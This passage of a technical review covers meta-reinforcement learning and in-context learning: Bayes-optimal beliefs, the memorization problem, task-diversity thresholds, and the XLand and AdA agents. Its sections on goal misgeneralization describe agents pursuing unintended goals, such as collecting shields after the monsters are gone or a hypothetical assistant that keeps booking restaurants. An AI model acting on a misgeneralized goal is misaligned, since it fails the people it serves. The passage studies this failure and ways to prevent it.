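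In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks. They tested RL² against a similar network that also learned to predict the next observation and reward, much as VariBAD does. In the easier tasks, both networks earned close to the optimal return, but the predictive network's internal states were closer to Bayesian beliefs. RL² can therefore behave almost optimally without storing its belief in a compact form.

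In harder tasks, the difference also affected behaviour. Wang and colleagues had encoded each possible payment in their eleven-armed bandit as a separate input, which helped the agent read the clue. Kuo and colleagues used a version without this help. RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the clue it gave, whereas the predictive network learned the optimal policy.

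The networks also differed in a task with two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger, which may move between steps, for a penalty of 1. Listening was correct 70% of the time in training and 80% in testing. In the test, the predictive network averaged −15.9, which was close to optimal, and RL² averaged −25.6. Training the predictive network's memory on the reward signal too did not bring its states closer to Bayesian beliefs, so the improvement seems to come mainly from learning to predict.

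Training also gives a network a prior, which can be wrong for a new problem. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on two-armed bandits in which the arms' reward probabilities always summed to one, so each arm gave information about both. These agents did better on such bandits than agents trained on independent arms, but did worse when the arms were independent, because a bad result on one arm no longer meant that the other was good.

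### Looking for a value signal

We cannot tell from a network's behaviour and beliefs how it turns experience into a choice. Wang and colleagues studied this process through behaviour, using a task in which each of two actions usually leads to one state and occasionally to another. After a rare transition led to a reward, their agent tended to switch to the action that usually leads to the rewarded state. Neuroscientists often take this pattern as a sign of planning with a model of the environment, although Wang and colleagues note that other explanations are possible.

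Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a different kind of computation in a small transformer. They gave it a record of random exploration in a new environment and had it choose the best action from a given state. In a 5×5 grid, it usually chose near-optimal moves once the record included a single visit to the reward. The transformer first computed where the remembered states lay relative to each other, then calculated the direction from the current state to the reward and moved that way.

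In branching mazes, the transformer marked its memories of moves on the path from the maze's entrance to the reward. If the current state was on that path, it used the marked memories to choose the correct branch. Otherwise, it usually moved back towards the entrance. In both environments, it stored intermediate results alongside its memories and used those results when it had to choose. Blocking its access to memories of the states between its current position and the reward did not impair its choices, which suggests that it was not planning the route step by step when it chose.

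Fang and Rajan also tested whether the transformer's activity encoded the current state's value. They trained linear readouts to predict γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the reward, and tested them on new environments. In the grid, these readouts were accurate, but readouts of a value based on straight-line distance were even more accurate, although the agent can't move diagonally. The apparent value was therefore probably a by-product of the transformer's map. In the branching mazes, the readouts were reliable only within two or three moves of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent through the whole maze.

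Moving the reward therefore changes which actions the transformer favours, and in that behavioural sense changes what it values, but it does not seem to use a stored value for each state to choose actions. Agents like RL² may do so, because they learn from reward, whereas the transformer learned by copying optimal actions. A linear readout could also miss a value stored in a more complicated form.

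Language models provide more direct evidence of an internal value signal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave simple reinforcement-learning problems to Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text. They found internal features that closely matched temporal-difference errors, which measure how far a new reward plus the estimated value of the next state differs from what the agent expected. Altering these features also changed the model's estimates of each action's value. The model was learning values from its context with fixed weights, but it had not been trained by reinforcement learning over a distribution of tasks.

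Neither study shows how a value signal shifts with the inferred task in an agent trained by meta-RL, and VariBAD's decoder predicts immediate rewards, not long-term value. Agents like Wang and colleagues' compute a value estimate, so researchers could show such an agent the same observation after different histories and see whether the estimate changes. However, that estimate gives the value of the agent's whole situation, which can stay the same even when the values of individual actions change. With only the red and blue buttons and one press left, the situation is worth 0.36 whether the first press on red won or lost, because the agent can now choose the better colour. But pressing red again is worth 0.36 after a win and −0.36 after a loss, so a conclusive test would have to measure the value of each action separately.

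## Why training must contain tasks that conflict

Training on many tasks rewards an agent for inferring its task only if the best action differs between tasks and the agent can't see which task it is in. In the example with the red and blue buttons, red is the better choice in task A and the worse one in task B, so a network wins more often by keeping track of its wins and losses. Suppose instead that red won 80% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B, and that always pressing red was the best policy in both. Training would then not reward the network for finding out which task it faced. The same would be true if red and blue kept their original odds but the buttons were round in A and square in B. The network could learn a fixed response to each shape and ignore its wins and losses, which would leave it with no way to cope with triangular buttons.

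### When one function solves every task

Yin, Tucker and colleagues call this the memorization problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019). They study networks that receive a few labelled examples from a new task and then predict the label for a new input. Like an agent's history, the examples are the evidence about the task.

In one problem, the network is given a picture of an object and must estimate how far the object is turned from its reference pose. The reference pose is arbitrary, so for an unfamiliar object the network can find it only from example pictures labelled with the correct angles. But Yin and colleagues used just 50 training objects, few enough for a network to recognize each one and store its reference pose in the weights. Such a network does well in training without using the examples, then fails on new objects. This differs from ordinary overfitting because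 the network can still handle new pictures of the training objects.

"Meta-Learning without Memorization" also gives the hypothetical example of a system that recommends prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the evidence is how that patient responded to earlier drugs. The system could learn to recognize the patients in its training data and ignore this evidence. It would then prescribe very accurately for those patients but fail to adapt to new ones.

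Memorization is complete when I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0. Here ŷ is the network's answer, D the examples, x the question and θ the weights. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, replacing the examples with those of another task would not change the answer.

Memorization can't succeed if the tasks are *mutually exclusive*, meaning no single function can solve them all without evidence about which task it faces. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) describes one task that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another that reverses the labels, so a network that ignores each task's examples can't get both right.

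Yin and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much the weights can store. A network that remembers every object's reference pose needs more information in its weights than one that works out the pose from examples. They therefore train the network to minimize

prediction error + β × KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ)).

The penalty applies only to the weights that could produce an answer without the examples. Training samples these weights from a learned distribution q, while r is a fixed bell curve. Penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and r limits how much information the weights can hold about the training tasks. If β is too small, the network memorizes the training tasks, and if β is too large, it can't store enough to do the task.

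The researchers tested the penalty on 15 new objects with two kinds of network. MAML adapts to the examples by making small changes to its weights. A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses the examples into a summary and keeps its weights fixed, much like a memory-based agent. The penalty cut the mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML and from 8.48 to 2.89 for the CNP. Weight decay, a standard defence against overfitting, only reduced the CNP's error to 6.86. Networks that memorized also had lower training error than those that used the examples, so choosing a network by its training error would have favoured memorization.

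In another test, the network had to recognize handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset after seeing one example of each. There were 20 possible labels, and each character kept the same label throughout training. MAML identified 7.8% of new characters correctly, barely better than the 5% expected from guessing. With the penalty, it identified 83.3%.

### Making the tasks conflict

Rajendran and colleagues change the tasks instead of restricting the network. In the pose problem, they draw a random offset for each task and add it to every angle, both in the examples and in the correct answer. The same picture then has different correct answers in different tasks, so the network has to work out the offset from the examples. They prove that

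H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the original answer Y given the question X, Y′ is the altered answer and ε is the offset. The result holds if the question and altered answer together determine the offset and the original answer. If the offset is equally likely to take any of four values, it adds two bits of uncertainty, which only the examples can resolve. Rotating or cropping pictures, a common way to add variety to image-recognition training, does not have this effect because the correct label stays the same.

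The offsets reduced MAML's pose error from 3.74 to 2.34. Yin and colleagues reported a higher starting error of 5.39 because they used a weight-decay setting that worsened the network's performance, which Rajendran and colleagues removed. Part of the improvement Yin and colleagues reported was therefore due to a weak baseline.

Another of their experiments separates the effects of conflict and variety between tasks. The network had to sort Mini-ImageNet pictures into five classes after seeing one example of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers kept the classes in fixed groups with fixed labels, accuracy on new classes was 30.2%. Shuffling the labels within those groups, which made the tasks conflict, raised accuracy to 42.7%. Also mixing the classes into new groups raised it to 46.0%, so most of the improvement came from the conflict.

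Training tasks don't always have to conflict, however. On Omniglot, the researchers' networks reached 98.1% accuracy with fixed labels and 98.7% with conflicting ones. They suggest that enough training data can prevent memorization. Their version of the test was also easier than Yin and colleagues', with five possible labels instead of 20, and they stopped training before the networks could overfit. Without conflicting tasks, a network may still learn to use the evidence, but it can also do well in training without using it.

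Designers can make tasks conflict by hiding the goal. *Meta-World* (2019) is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its simplest meta-learning test, the arm practises one skill, such as pushing an object, with 50 different starting and goal positions. The agent isn't shown the goal position, so the same observation can call for movements in different directions, and the agent has to find the goal by trial and error.

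Hiding the goal is still standard in this test, according to *METTA* (2026), but researchers usually show the agent the goal in the larger tests with 10 or 45 kinds of task. There, the agent mainly has to infer which kind of task it faces. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead hides the goal across all 50 kinds of task, so the agent has to infer both the kind of task and the goal.

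### What a successful agent must remember

The theory of Bayes-adaptive agents shows that a belief about the task is enough for optimal behaviour. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that some record of the task is also necessary when tasks conflict. In their setup, the agent knows its goal but not its domain, the hidden situation that determines what its actions do. Its memory at time t is Mₜ = f(hₜ), where hₜ is its history and f can be any way of condensing that history. The agent chooses its action using only this memory and the goal.

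Their Theorem 1 concerns two domains, σ and σ̃, and a state s† that the agent reaches in both while pursuing the same goal. It uses these quantities:

- t_σ is the time at which the agent reaches s† in domain σ, and t_σ̃ is the corresponding time in σ̃.
- ρ is a minimum probability that any sufficiently good policy is at s† at that time.
- γ is the discount factor.
- G_σ and G_σ̃ are the sets of good actions at s† in the two domains, and they have no action in common.
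- ε_gap is the value gap. In each domain, every good action is worth at least this much more than every other action, assuming the best possible choices afterwards.
- ε_opt is the agent's maximum shortfall. For every goal and domain, its expected return is within ε_opt of the best possible.

In domain σ, the probability that the agent chooses an action outside G_σ when it reaches s† is at most

η_σ = ε_opt / (ρ γ^t_σ ε_gap),

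and the same holds for σ̃. The theorem states that

TV(memory at s† in σ, memory at s† in σ̃) ≥ 1 − η_σ − η_σ̃,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. TV is total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose the agent always reaches s† one step after the start, so that ρ = 1, and that γ is 0.9, the value gap is 0.2 and the shortfall is 0.018. A wrong action loses at least 0.2 in value at s†, or 0.18 when discounted to the start, so the agent can choose wrongly at most 0.018/0.18 = 10% of the time. It therefore chooses an action from G_σ at least 90% of the time in σ and at most 10% of the time in σ̃. Because the same memory gives the same action probabilities, the total-variation distance between the agent's memory distributions in the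 two domains must be at least 0.8. If the domains were equally likely, an observer who saw only the agent's memory at s† could in principle identify the domain at least 90% of the time. With a shortfall of 0.09 or more, the theorem no longer guarantees that the memory distributions differ.

The theorem measures an agent's shortfall against an agent that already knows its domain. If nothing before s† distinguishes the domains, the agent's memory can't differ between them, and no agent can have a small enough shortfall for the bound to apply.

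An agent does not need to distinguish between domains that never conflict. Yamin and colleagues call two domains control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both for every state and goal. Even when the sets of near-optimal actions differ, they may share an action that works in both domains. For example, suppose a door opens with a red key or a master key in one domain, and with a blue key or a master key in the other. An agent that always takes the master key never needs to know which domain it is in.

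The theorem also shows only that an agent's memories must differ between domains, not that its terminal aims must. The reward for each goal is the same in every domain, so only the consequences of actions change. An agent needs different memories if it always wants to reach the same exit but must take different actions to get there in different domains. It also needs them if it wants to press "up" for its own sake in one domain and "down" in the other.

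Yamin and colleagues tested the theorem in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent sees its position and whether it has to reach the upper or lower end. In one domain the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. Reaching the correct end gives a reward of 1, and each move reduces the reward by 0.01. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. The table shows success rates averaged over eight training runs, and the classifier's accuracy after the agent had entered one arm of the fork and come back.

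| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy on returning to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sees a window of recent steps | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | – |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | – |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the four agents, because nothing in the corridor reveals the domain. One wrong turn reveals it, and the agents with memory retained that information. The agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always pressing the same button at the fork. It did worse because the two domains gave it contradictory training signals there, and it often hesitated or turned back until time ran out. A recurrent agent that was told the domain succeeded no more often than the best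 recurrent agent that had to infer it, so failed inference may not explain the recurrent agents' remaining errors.

### Conflicts that are rare or missing

Theorem 1 applies to agents that do well in every domain, but training usually rewards average performance, which a rare conflict barely affects. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result for averages. Suppose an agent sees a history that clearly indicates either task A or task B, then bets on whether red will win. Red wins 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it wins half its bets on average instead of 80%, a relative loss of 37.5%. But if such bets make up only 1% of the evaluation and the agent does everything else perfectly, its average loss is less than 0.4%. As Nayebi notes, no such theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions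 that its goals never test.

*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) uses a task in which the designer can set how often conflict occurs. Each of a fixed set of points has a usual label. The network sees some of the points with their labels, a fraction ε of which are flipped, and then has to repeat the label it saw for one of them. A network that memorizes the usual labels is correct with probability 1 − ε, so if 1% of labels are flipped, using the labels it was shown improves accuracy by at most one percentage point.

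The same reasoning applies to goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that an agent that always pursues the wrong goal can still count as almost optimal if that goal conflicts with the intended one rarely enough in training. In two of the three kinds of maze tested, including a version of *Keys and Chests*, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until the goals conflicted in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent has to collect a coin that is usually at the end of the level.

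The paper proposes choosing training levels by regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so a program that favours high-regret levels makes those conflicts more common. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed when 1% of the original levels contained a conflict, but every version of this method worked. The method needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In *Keys and Chests*, one version that estimated it from the agent's own best attempts did worse than ordinary training. A program that can only replay levels it has already drawn can't help if none of them contains a conflict.

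An agent can also lack experience of a conflict because its training runs are too short. In the Monster Gridworld from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent moves around a 14×14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gives a reward of 1, and a shield gives none. Colliding with a monster gives −1 if the agent has no shield. If it has one, the monster and one shield disappear instead. The best policy is to collect mainly shields while there are monsters, and mainly apples once the monsters are gone.

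The researchers trained agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step runs. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so in the shortest runs "collect shields" works nearly as well as "collect shields while there are monsters". In the longer tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters. Those trained on 25-step runs then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples, though less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred shields would. The agents trained on 100-step runs had experienced stretches without monsters, and behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step runs. Once the monsters were gone, both groups collected shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

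The 25-step agents failed because they lacked experience of situations where collecting shields left them with fewer apples and brought no benefit. They had enough information, since every agent could see the whole grid and the number of shields it held. More practice of the same kind would not have helped, since each agent trained for at least three billion steps, until its performance stopped improving. The agents may not have valued shields for their own sake, because an agent that expected more monsters to appear would also stock up on them.

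More varied training solved the problem here, but designers can't easily anticipate every feature that might change after training. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The assistant might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, even if it knew she now preferred video calls.

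## How the number and spread of training tasks change what is learned

When tasks conflict, a network has to use evidence about which one it faces. It can either remember the training tasks and work out which one it is in, or learn to infer any task of the same general kind. In the example with the red and blue buttons, red wins 80% of the time in task A and 20% of the time in task B. Suppose an agent trained only on those two tasks meets a third, in which red wins 60% of the time. After 12 wins and 8 losses on red, an agent that chooses between A and B is more than 99% sure it is in A, and values another press on red at about 0.60. An agent that starts by treating every winning rate as equally likely estimates the rate at 59% and values red at 0.18, close to the true 0.20. If a grey button always gave a reward of 0.30, the first agent would press red and the second would press grey.

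Most experiments on this question study networks that make predictions, because researchers can calculate both solutions exactly for simple prediction problems.

### Two ways to predict from the same examples

In in-context linear regression, a task is a hidden list of numbers, w. The network receives several inputs x, each a list of the same length as w, with their targets y = w·x + noise, where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It must then predict the target for a new input. Both solutions multiply the new input by an estimate of w, but they compute that estimate from the examples in different ways.

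Suppose the network trains on M tasks, w₁ to w_M, each equally often. The best estimate for those tasks is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here pᵢ is the probability of task i given the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits the examples badly gets little weight. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call this the *memorizing predictor*. Their *generalizing predictor* instead assumes that w could be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The best estimate is then ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

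ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs, y the targets, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks are −1 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. In a new task where w is 1, the first example is x = 1, y = 1. The memorizing predictor then estimates w at 1.99 and the generalizing predictor at 0.80. After four such examples, their estimates are 2.00 and 0.94, so the added evidence makes the memorizing predictor put more weight on the wrong task, w = 2. The memorizing predictor does better on a training task, however. If w is 2, it estimates 2.00 after the single example x = 1, y = 2, while the generalizing predictor estimates 1.60.

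### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that the number of training tasks affects which predictor a trained transformer resembles. Each task was a list of eight numbers, and the transformer saw up to 16 examples. They drew M tasks from a bell curve before training and reused them throughout, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They tested the transformer on the training tasks and on new ones from the same bell curve.

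With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the network closely matched the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions became more like those of the generalizing predictor. With 32,768 (2¹⁵), it matched ridge regression even on new tasks midway between two training tasks.

To find where the change occurred, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and gave the network more practice on each. Extra practice encouraged memorization when there were between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but made the network more like ridge regression when there were 2¹⁵ or more. The researchers call the point between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ the *task-diversity threshold*. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Doubling the length of the lists roughly doubled the threshold, although the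 range of possible tasks grows exponentially with length.

The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, however many there are, so a network that solves new tasks as well as ridge regression must have a slightly higher training error. Ortega and colleagues' argument that an agent becomes Bayes-optimal if it fully maximizes its training objective still holds. These networks can solve new tasks because they do not fully maximize that objective. Imprecise memory alone does not explain their success. Raventós and colleagues also tested a memorizing predictor that blurs each stored task by the amount that works best on new tasks, and the network still did better.

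The way a network learns may affect how much accuracy it loses on its training tasks as their number grows. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that develops its own features with one that relies on a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity. Increasing the number of tasks from 24 to 192, while keeping the total amount of data fixed, narrowed the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new tasks for both learners. The kernel learner became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

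### Why a network accepts a worse fit

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the choice as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it needs a stored list of tasks that gets longer as the designer adds more. The researchers model the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors. After N training steps, the memorizing predictor's share is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

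η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training error, and ΔK is its extra complexity. The researchers estimate ΔK by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. They fit the constants γ and α, and a third constant within ΔK, to the behaviour of trained networks.

Early in training, N is small, so the penalty for complexity outweighs the better fit from memorizing, and the network generalizes. As N grows, fit matters more, and a network that could solve new tasks may lose that ability. Adding tasks delays this change because it makes the memorized list longer and usually shrinks its advantage in fit. Wider networks memorized more. In the model, this happens because their penalty for complexity is smaller.

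The model predicted the networks' outputs well in regression, in a classification problem and in a task where the networks predicted draws from urns with unknown mixtures of balls. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. The complexity measure is less convincing, because in three of the classification conditions the researchers had to multiply the generalizing predictor's measured size by five to get a good fit.

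Raventós and colleagues found that training longer above the threshold brings the network closer to ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this continues indefinitely. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both the generalizing and the memorizing predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. They think the network would probably begin to move away from the generalizing predictor after enough training, though they did not train it long enough to see this. But when Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times as long, its threshold did not move.

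Both accounts could be right for different numbers of tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that jump between ten states, with a different table of next-state probabilities for each task. With fewer than about 94 tasks, the network memorized the tables without first learning to estimate new ones. Between 94 and about 7,000 tasks, it learned to generalize and then, with enough training, switched to memorizing. Above 7,000, they expect it to keep generalizing however long it trains, because it can't store and retrieve that many tables. They extrapolated this second threshold from how much longer the generalizing phase lasted as they added tasks.

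The lower threshold depends on which solution the network learns faster. Slowing the learning of the generalizing solution roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the true identity of each training task made memorizing easier and raised the threshold about tenfold, so this information can make a network less likely to learn how to handle new tasks.

Gibson and colleagues also found that the two solutions use different circuits. The generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. The memorizing circuit condenses the sequence into a *task vector*, which later layers combine with the current state to retrieve a stored table. When the researchers gave the network a sequence from task A but replaced its task vector with one from task B, it predicted the next state using task B's table. An agent whose values depended on a similar vector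 could be made to value an action as if it were in a different task.

However, finding a task vector would not prove that an agent has memorized its tasks. Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified model with only this second circuit, and it also learned to generalize if the vector was large enough and there were enough training tasks.

### How much of the task space training must cover

Raventós and colleagues drew the training and test tasks from the same bell curve, so even a short list of training tasks was spread over the full range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested training that covers only part of the range. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, or equivalently a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap extending to an angle φ from one pole, so φ = 90° covers half the sphere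 and φ = 180° covers all of it.

Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did almost equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. Adding noise to the targets moved the transition to about 135°. A similar transition appeared in a classification problem and in nonlinear regression, although in one version of the nonlinear regression it came at about 60°.

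The untrained region is smaller than the angle may suggest, because a 120° cap covers 75% of a sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. But the transition stayed near 120° when the researchers changed the number of dimensions, so the share of the surface covered does not seem to determine where the transition occurs.

A Bayesian predictor whose prior includes only the cap assigns zero probability to every task outside it, so the networks could solve unfamiliar tasks only because they departed from the Bayesian optimum for their training, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. But narrow training helped when there were only a few examples. Networks trained on caps of up to about 90° then beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap, because training had already ruled out most other possibilities.

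Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks to compare the effects of the number and spread of training tasks. With too few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks in a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside. They handled new tasks everywhere only when the training tasks were numerous and widely spread. The training mazes in *Keys and Chests* resemble tasks from a narrow cap, so more mazes of the same kind would probably not have taught the agent to ignore useless keys.

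The frequency of extreme tasks also affects what a network learns. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) studied heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks are more common than under a bell curve. Their theory and their experiments on numerical prediction indicate that heavy tails help a network identify the right task when test tasks differ from the training tasks. However, heavy tails also make the network generalize less well when it has little training data.

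Even a network that can solve regression tasks in every direction may not have learned a fully general method. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that transformers' accuracy collapsed when the researchers rescaled the targets or widened the range of inputs, in settings where classical methods generalize exactly. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer did much worse than gradient descent, a standard optimization method, on targets unlike those in its training. Training therefore has to vary every feature that might change in use, including the size of the rewards if the network is an agent.

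### From prediction to action

The experiments so far all concern prediction, where a network's outputs do not affect which examples it sees next. An agent's actions partly determine what evidence it gets, so the thresholds above are not a guide to how many tasks an agent needs.

The two solutions do carry over to value gating, because estimating an action's value means predicting its return. An agent that has memorized a fixed list of training tasks can adjust its valuations appropriately as it moves between those tasks, but in an unfamiliar task it can only select or blend the valuations it learned for them.

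Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, studied agents in Banyan, an environment where an agent moves around a 6×6 grid, combining and transforming objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the grid and a description of the goal, but not the recipe. The researchers can separately vary the layout of the walls, the objects in the recipe, and the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which others. The agents' memory clears after each trial, and their weights keep changing. Banyan therefore tests how well learning transfers to new tasks, rather than how well an agent with fixed weights infers its task over several trials.

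The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to another with new layouts, objects or recipe structures. When the first set had little diversity, success dropped sharply at the switch. Increasing any of the three kinds of diversity brought the drop closer to zero. Diversity helped less in a version with continuous movement, where training on 1,000 assignments of objects instead of one reduced the drop in the success rate from about 95 percentage points to 50.

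After training on the second set, agents that had seen more recipe structures also did better on the first set than those that had seen fewer. Training on more layouts or objects had no visible effect of this kind. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse the same order of steps with new walls or objects, but has to learn a new order for each structure.

Some of the agents estimated the value of each action and usually chose the one with the highest estimate. More diversity of any kind led to smaller temporal-difference errors in these estimates at the start of the second set of tasks, so the agents' valuations suited the new tasks better before any training on them. The smaller errors do not seem to be a side effect of poor performance, since the more diversely trained agents also succeeded more often. But the agents could see the goal, so these results are evidence that valuations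 can adjust to a new visible goal, not that agents can infer a hidden goal from rewards.

Too much diversity hindered further learning. The researchers trained agents on ten sets of tasks, one after another, each with up to 256 layouts and 256 recipe structures. With 16 of each, the agents' success rate at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% to 81% after the third set. Yet these agents' success rate on the first set rose from 77% to 93% by the end, with no further practice on it. They were still learning what all the tasks had in common, but had become worse at learning what was specific to each new set.

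Larger networks, a transformer memory and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the problem. It also appeared in Kinetix, a physics-based environment. These results apply to agents that keep training as their tasks change. They do not show that diversity harms an agent that adapts through memory alone.

For such agents, both the training tasks and the design of the memory matter. In *METTA*, an agent with a memory module that adapts during use did much better than RL² on kinds of robot-arm tasks left out of training. Adding tasks may therefore help only if the memory can use the evidence they provide. This is one reason to examine AdA, a transformer-based agent whose developers also varied the number of training tasks.

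## XLand and AdA: what the agents are told and what they must infer

DeepMind trained AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that can generate an enormous variety of tasks. Earlier XLand agents had learned to play games they had never seen. AdA, which came two years later, also learned to improve at an unfamiliar task over several trials. Both kinds of agent receive a description of their goal at every step, so they only have to work out how to achieve it. They therefore provide good evidence about how the value of a means depends on the inferred task, but little about whether an agent can infer its goal.

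### XLand: unfamiliar games with a stated goal

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand. According to DeepMind's summary (2021), each task combines a game, a world and co-players. The world is a landscape of floors, walls and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players see it in first person and can carry objects. The co-players are other agents, and the game gives each player its own goal.

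Goals consist of statements about the world that are either true or false, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal can require several statements to be true at once, and can offer up to three alternatives. The player earns a reward of 1 at every step when its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. A run lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the return depends on how soon the player satisfies the goal and for how long. Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 basic statements are enough for more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

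The agent receives its own goal in encoded form, but not the goals of the other players. It doesn't observe its reward either, so it has to use what it sees to judge whether it has succeeded. It could not discover a hidden reward rule by trial and error, because it would never find out which attempts were rewarded.

Training had three layers:

- **Choosing tasks.** The training program ran the agent and a randomly acting player ten times each on every proposed task. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored highly, usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly.
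- **Comparing agents.** Several agents trained in parallel. When one was better than another across the board, the weaker agent took over its weights and a slightly altered version of its settings for choosing tasks.
- **Training in generations.** Each of five generations began by imitating the best agent of the one before. The first two earned reward for any change in whether the goal was satisfied, which encouraged them to experiment with objects.

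Choosing tasks mattered most in the later generations. Without it, the score that agents reached or exceeded on 90% of test tasks fell by about 65%.

The test set contained 11,746 tasks the agents had not seen in training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, including every task a person could have solved. It also handled hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of training.

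The network's design makes some of its valuations visible. An agent that can satisfy its goal in several ways is free to ignore all but one of them, so the goal as a whole is worth at least as much as its best alternative:

V\*(g) ≥ max_i V\*(gᵢ),

where g is the whole goal, gᵢ is one alternative and V\* is the value under the best possible policy. Stooke and colleagues built this into the network. It estimates the value of each alternative separately, and when one of them looks better than the current estimate for the whole goal, the network bases its action on that alternative.

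In one run, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first it could see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere, and the estimated value of the whole goal was closest to that of the floor option. After about 2.5 seconds, the agent saw the sphere. The estimated value of the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. The value signal thus changed within a single run, in a network designed to act on it. However, this is one example that the researchers selected, and the agent knew from the start that both options earned the same reward, so the sphere's position changed only how easily the agent could get it.

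An object's value can also depend on another player. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, players earn reward for holding a yellow, purple or black sphere unless the opponent holds one that beats it. Stooke and colleagues tested agents against an opponent that always tried to hold the yellow sphere, which made the black one worthless. The fourth-generation agent tended to pick a sphere at random. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere from the opponent and kept it. Neither agent deliberately went for the purple sphere, which beats yellow, so even the better agent had learned only part of how the spheres' values depend on the opponent.

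### What XLand 2.0 hides

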